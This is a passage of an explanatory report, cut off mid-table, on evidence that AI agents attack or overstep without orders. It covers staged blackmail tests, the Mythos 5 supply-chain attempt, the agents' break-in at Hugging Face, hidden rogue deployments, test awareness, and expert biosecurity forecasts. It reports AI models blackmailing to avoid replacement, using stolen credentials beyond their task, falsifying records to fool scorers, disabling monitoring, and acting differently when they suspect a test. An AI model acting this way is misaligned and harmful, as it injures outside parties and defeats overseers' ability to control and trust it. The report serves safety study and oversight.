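Case reports and statistics mostly concern attacks that people ordered. Whether an AI system would attack without an order depends on its tendencies, which tests of its abilities don't measure. When the Astra models broke into the Zero Energy network, they were doing what the testers had asked, and Mathur notes that the internet was off. The result shows that the models can take over such a network, but not whether they would attack a stranger's network if that were the easiest way to finish a task.

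To measure how often an AI system acts outside its instructions, researchers give it a goal, put an obstacle in its way and leave a forbidden way around it. For example, an agent might have to finish a sales report by noon without access to the figures, then find a colleague's password in an old email. It can ask for access, admit that it failed, or use the password. The researchers run the scenario many times and count how often the agent does the forbidden thing. They then change one detail, such as the wording of the instructions, and count again. AISI (2026) calls the property being tested "alignment", meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given.

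### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind, first on its own model Claude Opus 4. According to the company's description, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model had access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the engineer went ahead.

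In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which extended the research to 16 models from several developers. Each model worked as an agent at a fictional company. VentureBeat reports that leading models used blackmail in 65% to 96% of runs when they faced replacement and their goal conflicted with the company's. In other scenarios, some models leaked defence blueprints or took steps that could have led to someone's death.

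The main objection is that the scenarios left the models few other choices. Anthropic agrees that it deliberately closed off the ethical ways for a model to reach its goal, and reports that models preferred those ways when they were open. At the time, it also knew of no case of this behaviour in real use. The 96% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone at work. But the behaviour was still unacceptable, because the models could have accepted failure. An employee who learns they are about to be dismissed may also have no honest way to keep the job, and most don't blackmail their manager.

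Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers' view that such consistency across developers pointed to a fundamental risk rather than a quirk of one company's methods. More recent models vary much more. In the office scenarios of Zhang and colleagues, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro often took the harmful action and Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever did. These results show that high rates are not inevitable, but they can't show how far any developer has improved, because the scenarios differed from Anthropic's.

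### 122 runs with the internet on

At the end of 2025, there was little sign of such behaviour outside staged scenarios. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that none of the models AISI had tested by then showed harmful spontaneous behaviour. Such behaviour appeared in July 2026, during a test that was not designed to measure models' tendencies.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which the institute compared a new cyber range with an existing one by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. The agents had internet access so they could download tools, and the testers had switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do. On 28 July, security staff noticed data leaving the test machines through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within about an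 hour.

The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, took 17 of them in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |
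| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

These shares are rough, partly because the five other models had only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaves in one run out of ten would show no misbehavior in nine runs about 39% of the time. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore reflect fewer than nine separate decisions to attack.

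In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that the real target will install. It submitted the code to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It had researched the project's maintainers, and it created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. It also sent files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to follow.

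The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. But it judged that several cases came close to causing harm, that preventing it depended on people being vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the agents had not escaped. These runs therefore differ from evaluations that reached real companies because of a configuration error. People had also set the goal of solving a hacking challenge, but Mythos 5 chose to deceive a stranger to achieve it and looked for another way when it met resistance. This adaptation is the strongest reason to treat Mythos 5 as a threat actor in this case.

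### Whether Mythos 5 knew its target was real

Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information would be the remedy. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident to test whether Mythos 5 had made such a mistake (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software around the model periodically replaces the text so far with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, while another program simulated the internet's responses so that the model's actions could have no real effects. In separate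 copies of the session, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four pieces of added information, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16, it still attacked in every sample.

Five of the six other models in the comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not. The size of this gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for just three models, all from Anthropic.

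Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file called CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for Anthropic's programming assistant. A human programmer who uses the assistant might have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. If the errors had come from carelessness alone, some would probably have supported the opposite conclusion.

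The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training which favours finishing tasks causes it. That explanation would fit the evidence on reward hacking better than a drive for power or survival would. They admit that their evidence is indirect, because they lack details of how Anthropic trained the model.

Kumari reports the results of Anthropic's own replay in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The replay started from a chosen point in the original record, after Mythos 5's first attempts at the challenge had failed. The 83% therefore measures how often the model takes the last step from that point, and it can't replace the 21% from the table.

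### Simulated attacks by other models

A single incident can't show how common such behaviour is, so AISI built simulations that resembled it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published in September. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews of its code. The testers had again switched off the filters meant to block such activity.

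In OpenAI's own alignment tests, by contrast, Astra was the less likely of the two to break security and safety rules in general. Both findings could be correct. A model can break fewer rules on average and still be more likely to break a particular rule during a difficult hacking task, and that risk matters more than the average to an outsider whose software is the target.

In October, Järviniemi and colleagues reported tests of eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Each model started with a hacking challenge that named a target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

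| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
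| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same score, but their reasons for not attacking suggest that GPT-5.5 is less trustworthy. It mostly held back because it met or expected difficulties, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. The rate for Claude Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because many of its runs ended early when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

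### What raises and lowers the rates

Agents appear more likely to misbehave when a task seems impossible. In some of the July runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI thinks this pushed agents towards more extreme methods, but it can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. Milder cheating is common even when nothing has gone wrong. A week before the incident, AISI reported finding it in all of its hacking evaluations.

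Clear prohibitions help, but they don't always work. The institute had not told the July agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training. In the replay of the incident, the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary containing all 16 pieces of information. Mythos 5 then attacked in 3 of 25 samples, whereas it had attacked every time before. Developers usually put such limits in the main instructions rather than in a summary, and a model might give them more weight there. But when AISI rewrote the instructions for the September simulation to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked targets on the simulated internet.

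An AI system can take a vague reply as permission to do something it was told not to do. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as permission, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A company would create the same problem if it let agents run overnight with a standard reply to every question.

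Greater ability can also raise the rate of attacks, because more capable models can get past practical barriers. Mythos 5 gave up on some simulated attacks after failing to get an email account or to pass GitHub's check for automated users. Järviniemi and colleagues think such barriers may partly explain why the rate rose from Claude Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. Ability isn't the only factor, though, since the Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 hardly ever attacked.

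### Unauthorised agents inside AI companies

Developers are the first to use their newest models, often giving them wide access to the company's own systems. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how their staff used the models. METR published its conclusions in the *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026.

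METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent with a programming task might start extra copies of itself on the company's computers and leave them running after the task ends. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to do this on a small scale. They lacked the means to make such a deployment highly robust, so a developer that tried to find it and shut it down could expect to succeed.

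METR judged that the three conditions could plausibly all be present, but it did not calculate how often an agent would act on them. The judgement also predates GPT-6 Astra, and METR expected rogue deployments to become harder to stop as models improved. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy newsletter Secure AI Now, reports that METR also found exploitable weaknesses in the monitoring meant to catch misbehaving agents, but acknowledges that METR does not think current agents could take over a company or anything larger.

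### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when it notices that it is being tested, and it often has clues. In April 2026, AISI described an agent in one of its sandboxes that worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of one of its operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

A test can overstate the danger if the model infers that its surroundings are simulated and attacks on the assumption that nobody can get hurt. It can also understate the danger, because a model that detects a check on whether it obeys the rules may behave unusually well.

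GPT-6 Astra's 32% may be too high for the first of these reasons. In 89% of its runs in the October simulations, it wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other models in fewer than 10%. The attacks still broke the rules of the task, but they are weaker evidence of what Astra would do on the real internet.

The near-zero rates of the newest Claude models may be too low. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while later Anthropic models did so much more often. Suppose two models would each attack in 40% of the situations they believe to be real, and never when they suspect an alignment test. If one suspects 2% of tests and the other suspects 95%, the first will score 39% and the second 2%, although they are equally dangerous in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues say they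 can't tell how much of the improvement after Mythos 5 comes from models suspecting tests more often.

A model that attacks only what it believes to be simulated is safe only if that belief is reliable. Mythos 5's belief was not reliable in the replays, and it treated a real maintainer as simulated. Anthropic has described four other incidents in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence of failure even when the model believed it was in a simulation.

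Much of what researchers know about whether models recognise tests comes from the models' written reasoning, which may leave out what influenced the behaviour. A model could recognise a test without writing anything about it. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the October test was for, it said in 45% of its answers that it was a test of alignment, far more often than it had raised the idea during the task. Part of this difference could arise because the question prompts the model to think about a purpose it had not considered before.

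### From a test to ordinary use

Researchers choose scenarios in which something can go wrong, often dramatically. This is sensible, because uneventful office tasks would teach them little. But the rates they report apply to difficult situations, and the number of attacks in ordinary use also depends on how often such situations arise.

Suppose a model attacks in 60% of situations like those in the test, and people give it 10 million tasks a day. It will attack six times a day if one task in a million leads to such a situation, but only about once every five and a half months if one in a billion does. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often such situations arise. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and the public versions of these models have filters that the testers switched off.

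The hacking scenarios are also unusual because the model's job is to break into something. An agent ordered to attack one computer may find it easier to attack another than an agent booking flights would. Järviniemi and colleagues make no claim about other kinds of work. Anthropic's blackmail scenario did involve office work, but it left the model far less choice than such work usually does.

A model that scores zero may still fail on rare occasions. A model that attacks in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without an attack, and a 1% rate could matter a great deal for a widely used agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

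Short tests can miss behaviour that takes time to appear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic carried out before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, while the company was monitoring the model's use. The simulations of September and October had a different limitation because AISI designed them after seeing the July attack. They are good at finding that failure in other models, but researchers have no comparable way to find a failure that no model has yet shown.

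## Incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets programmers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. Simulations cannot settle whether an agent would do this to a real company. Both companies have published reconstructions of the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an outside account of what the agents did and why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another research organisation.

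### Warning signs in May and June

OpenAI's technical report traces the behaviour to a training run on 8 May. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access, so the task was impossible. It tried to get online through an internal service that supplied agents with software packages, and failed. On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note on the same service asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board that no person had planned.

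A day later, an agent looking for the same file searched Hugging Face with someone else's access key, which had leaked online. By 26 May, agents were using a flaw in the package service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around that time.

On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and found that the agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage. OpenAI took the service offline, made fixes and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

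The replacement service started with none of the old messages, but agents were leaving each other new ones within a day of the restart. Many of these agents ran on a model that had trained while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI thinks this training probably made the idea of leaving messages more obvious to them.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In its report, OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It also says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the significance of the message board at the time.

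### A test with impossible tasks

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each of its 898 tasks gives the agent a target program and a flaw in it. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. Under the instructions, no other method would count.

The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks have no solution, because the specified flaw cannot be used in the way the task requires. OpenAI found 198 tasks, or 22%, that no model had solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which is strong evidence that impossible tasks led agents to look for other ways to succeed.

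About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. As is usual in such tests, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking. It launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and some had enough computing budget to run for days.

### 1,200 agents on a message board

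Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart.

The agents became fairly well organised. They set up personal mailboxes, agreed on who could change shared files, and gave each other a chance to veto risky steps. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. After another agent accidentally impersonated a colleague, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The system didn't always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

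Some agents gave up their own chance of success by running experiments that could crash their own test environment, so that the others could learn from the result. They usually did this when they had little computing budget left. When one agent hesitated, another pressed it to keep its promise, saying the information would "save hundreds".

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the target. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scoring program would check the record of their actions and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to deceive the scoring program they expected, and this effort led them to Hugging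 Face.

### The break-in

The agents were trying to find out how the ExploitGym scorer worked, and Hugging Face might have held records of other attempts that could show this. By then, OpenAI's containment had failed and the agents could reach the open internet. On 10 July, an agent found working login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and posted them on the board.

Early on 11 July, the same agent extracted private data from one of Hugging Face's servers. Other agents then stopped what they were doing to join the attack, and the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 joined in all. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's systems for the first time. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

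According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the units that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes access to a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's own credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets.

The agents also used other people's accounts. They stored stolen credentials in an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1 and launched part of the attack from a customer's application on the cloud service Modal. OpenAI found no wider damage at Organization 1, and Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

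According to excerpts in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian-links.exe.xyz), Hugging Face's own timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and puts the agents' time inside the company's systems at roughly two and a half days. Commenting on that timeline in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) calls the attack very sophisticated. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the reconstruction, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

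### How the attack ended

The attack weakened sharply before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the agents' runs, but don't know why.

Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. It had detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, SecurityBrief UK reports. It announced the break-in on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI system. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

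On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems led its staff back to ExploitGym. The next day they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same event. OpenAI had come to suspect its own agents nine days after the first commands ran on Hugging Face's systems. It told the public on 21 July.

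Shutting everything down took longer still. The 19 July alert came from new runs, after most of the attackers had stopped. In one run, agents based on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator control of the package service. On 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI reported that the main family of models had been shut down by 23 July, then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. Other agents could still use the access that earlier ones had gained, so the agents did not need to copy themselves anywhere to cause this trouble.

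### What the agents wanted and what they knew

OpenAI says in its report that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think most of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. When asked for each agent's main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these results carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

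This was reward hacking on either account, but the difference matters for safety because an agent that studies how its examiner works may learn to fool other checks too, whereas one that steals answers has found one shortcut.

The investigation published in August found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another gave its reasons for carrying on anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These findings make it hard to believe the suggestion in Fortune's late-July article that the AI did not know it was hacking.

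A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and took no part. Another had a stolen key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It chose not to do either, but kept exploring with other stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A fourth vetoed this as social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the email was never sent. The fourth agent was itself helping to break into a company, so its objection suggests that ethical training can stop some actions while failing to stop worse ones.

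None of the agents warned a human. A search of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning, found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some thought that reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.

Many agents aimed to falsify the record of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain false output that agents inserted, all of it in small tests. The agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, and they rarely wrote about hiding from people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. But the investigators found false output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, so this is reassuring only if the monitors use a different record.

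### What the investigators could not examine

The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their evidence dates from 7 July or later. They agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked and how far the security breach went. They therefore say little about the warning signs in May or the events of 19 July.

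OpenAI could also remove unpublished information from the investigators' report. The investigators say they noted in the report any case where OpenAI withheld information important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The three investigators could not run the internal model that did most of the hacking. They also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying. They saw no sign that it lied, but are not confident that they would have noticed.

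The basic facts are nevertheless well supported. The investigators traced a random sample of messages to their senders and estimate that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion separately. The conclusions about motive are less certain because they depend on one AI system's reading of what other AI systems wrote.

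### Other cases

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests, in incidents going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A harmful software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 outside systems. The testers had wrongly told the models that they were in a closed simulation. Models from Google and Meta were involved in separate incidents during an outside contractor's tests.

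Agents have also reached government systems, including the Australian Medicare portal. In a November lawsuit against OpenAI, California alleged that the company's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed a filter meant to limit its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run. This was a failure of containment, but questioning a chatbot does not count as breaking into an outside system.

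The table applies the checklist for threat actors to these cases and to the agent that used a leaked key in May. A dash means the published accounts named above don't contain the answer.

| Case | Who set the goal? | Who chose the harmful step? | Was it forbidden? | Did the agent persist? | Could it outlast a shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training run, 13 May | A person set a harmless task | The agent | – | Yes, it used the key after ordinary searches failed | – |
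| Hugging Face, July | A person set a hacking test on an isolated target | The agents | In general terms, since only one method counted | Yes, and some tried to disguise what they did | In part, because later agents reused the access |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | A person set a hacking test | The models, after testers told them it was a simulation | – | – | – |
| Australian government websites, June (alleged) | – | The agents, according to the lawsuit | – | – | – |
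| OpenAI training run, 20 September | A person set a training task | The agent | In effect, since a filter limited access | Yes, it got past the filter | No, OpenAI stopped the run |

The Hugging Face break-in is the strongest case for calling AI agents a threat actor. Nobody ordered the attack, the agents knew that it lay outside their task, and they kept finding new routes when one closed. However, a person had set the original goal of passing the test, so the agents did not invent their own aim. Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence because the models may have mistaken real companies for part of the exercise. That excuse is not always convincing, though. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, the model gave bad reasons for believing that its target was simulated.

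### California's lawsuit and the rival explanations

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking an unfair competition law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tests its models. The state wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a $2,500 penalty on each defendant for every violation proven.

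*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the state's claim that poor security made the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Bonta blames a company culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and says the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents".

According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody has confirmed that these were 80 separate cyberattacks. Without knowing what each agent did and how long it took to stop, the total is a poor measure of how serious these events were. No court has ruled on any of the state's claims.

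OpenAI replies that California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri points to the reports the company has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Both sides may be partly right. Anthropic's incidents show that the problem isn't confined to OpenAI, but competitors' mistakes are not evidence that OpenAI took enough care. The state's best evidence is what happened between 26 June and 7 July. OpenAI's staff knew that agents had turned an internal service into a message board and taken control of it. They took the service offline, then restarted the tests two days later. Further escapes were foreseeable at that point, but it is less clear that anyone should have foreseen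 700 agents attacking another company.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded its alignment training had failed as much as its security. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking out of the limits of a task, and that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal model. The company calls the break-in an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But the behaviour that led to the attack was not rare, as agents had built message boards in May and again in July, after OpenAI had wiped the old one.

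Some researchers see the break-in as an early form of loss of control. This is reasonable in the ordinary sense of the term, because OpenAI could not stop an attack it didn't know about, and new agents were still regaining access a week after the old ones had left Hugging Face. But the break-in falls well short of the stricter definition by Bengio and colleagues, because once OpenAI understood what was happening, it had a clear way to regain control and used it.

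SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the attack's speed and autonomy were new, because the agents relied heavily on exposed credentials and familiar precautions would have helped. This is good advice for defenders, but it understates the agents' skill, since they also found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation.

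### What the cases have in common

Where published accounts describe the agents' situation, the known cases happened during tests or training. In the most serious cases, the agents' task was to hack something, and the developer had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. At OpenAI, thousands of copies could also communicate through a shared service. None of these conditions is present when someone asks a chatbot to plan a holiday.

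After the incident, OpenAI tested how much the conditions matter by measuring how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers use. OpenAI also replayed some of the July runs through a second model that reviews risky actions. This model would have flagged most of the dangerous ones if it had been switched on. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI was testing its own products.

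Even after a hundredfold reduction, many attacks could still occur if enough people use a model, and nobody knows how often users give it tasks this difficult.

The May incidents are a better guide to ordinary use than the July attack because the agents were doing office work and looking for scientific data. Missing files and blocked websites are common problems at work, and one agent responded to such a problem by using a stranger's access key. The harm was slight compared with the harm to Hugging Face, but the agents had not been given a hacking task and were not part of a large group.

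According to the Associated Press, the lawsuit cites an October report by OpenAI, which found that agents deployed inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable the monitoring meant to watch them. This is not an attack on an outsider, but monitoring is one of the main ways a company would discover one.

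## What experts forecast

No one is known to have started a major epidemic with AI's help, so nobody can calculate the risk from past cases. A government deciding whether to make companies check who orders synthetic DNA can't wait for the first case. Experts can estimate the risk by combining evidence that no single study covers, such as how hard the laboratory work is, how many people would attempt it and how fast AI is improving. Surveying many experts also shows how much they disagree.

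People who forecast rare events get almost no feedback on their accuracy. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but someone who puts a yearly risk at 0.3% could work for a whole career without finding out whether 0.03% would have been closer. Experts also tend to read the same papers, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, and those who know a lot about viruses may know little about AI.

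### The risk of an epidemic caused by people

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published what it called the largest study so far of expert views on AI and biological weapons. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the results. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI had gained certain abilities. The table shows the median expert's answers.

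| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline risk, and safeguards remove 0.85 points. The experts therefore thought safeguards could remove about 89% of the risk that AI adds, or 68% of the total risk. These percentages are approximate because they compare medians, and the median expert may differ from row to row.

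Under these safeguards, AI companies would keep their best models' parameters secret and stop users from getting around the models' refusals, and the law would require companies that make DNA to check their customers and orders. The 89% is an opinion about how well these measures would work, since nobody has tested them together. The AI safeguards would be hard to achieve now, because developers keep publishing open-weight models that are only months behind the best closed ones.

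Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. But the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists by April 2025. AI had probably also gained a second ability in the study, answering long questions about biological threats.

In a later survey, the institute asked 77 people, 30 of them superforecasters, about a slightly broader event in 2028, an outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Their median forecast was again 0.3%, rather than 1.5%, although AI had already passed the virology test. The two surveys polled different groups, which may explain part of the difference. The earlier experts may also have expected AI to do this well on the test only in a much more advanced world than the one in which it did.

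The median in the later survey conveys little because the forecasts varied so widely. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a quarter of the 77 forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more. Those figures correspond to one such outbreak in 20,000 years and one in a century. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning that AI had given novices little measurable help in the laboratory trial. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of answers narrowed.

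In the summary of the bioterrorism study, Righetti gives a sixfold increase for attacks by very small groups (from 0.1% to 0.6% a year), similar to the fivefold increase in the 2025 study. The two estimates are not fully independent, since Righetti thanks the institute for helping to run the survey behind part of that work. Righetti counts only deliberate attacks, while the institute's later survey also counted accidental laboratory leaks.

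### Judgements from before the summer of 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, covers more subjects but gives few probabilities. Over 100 experts contributed to it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The table sorts the report's main judgements by how firm they are.

| Subject | Well established | Uncertain | Disputed |
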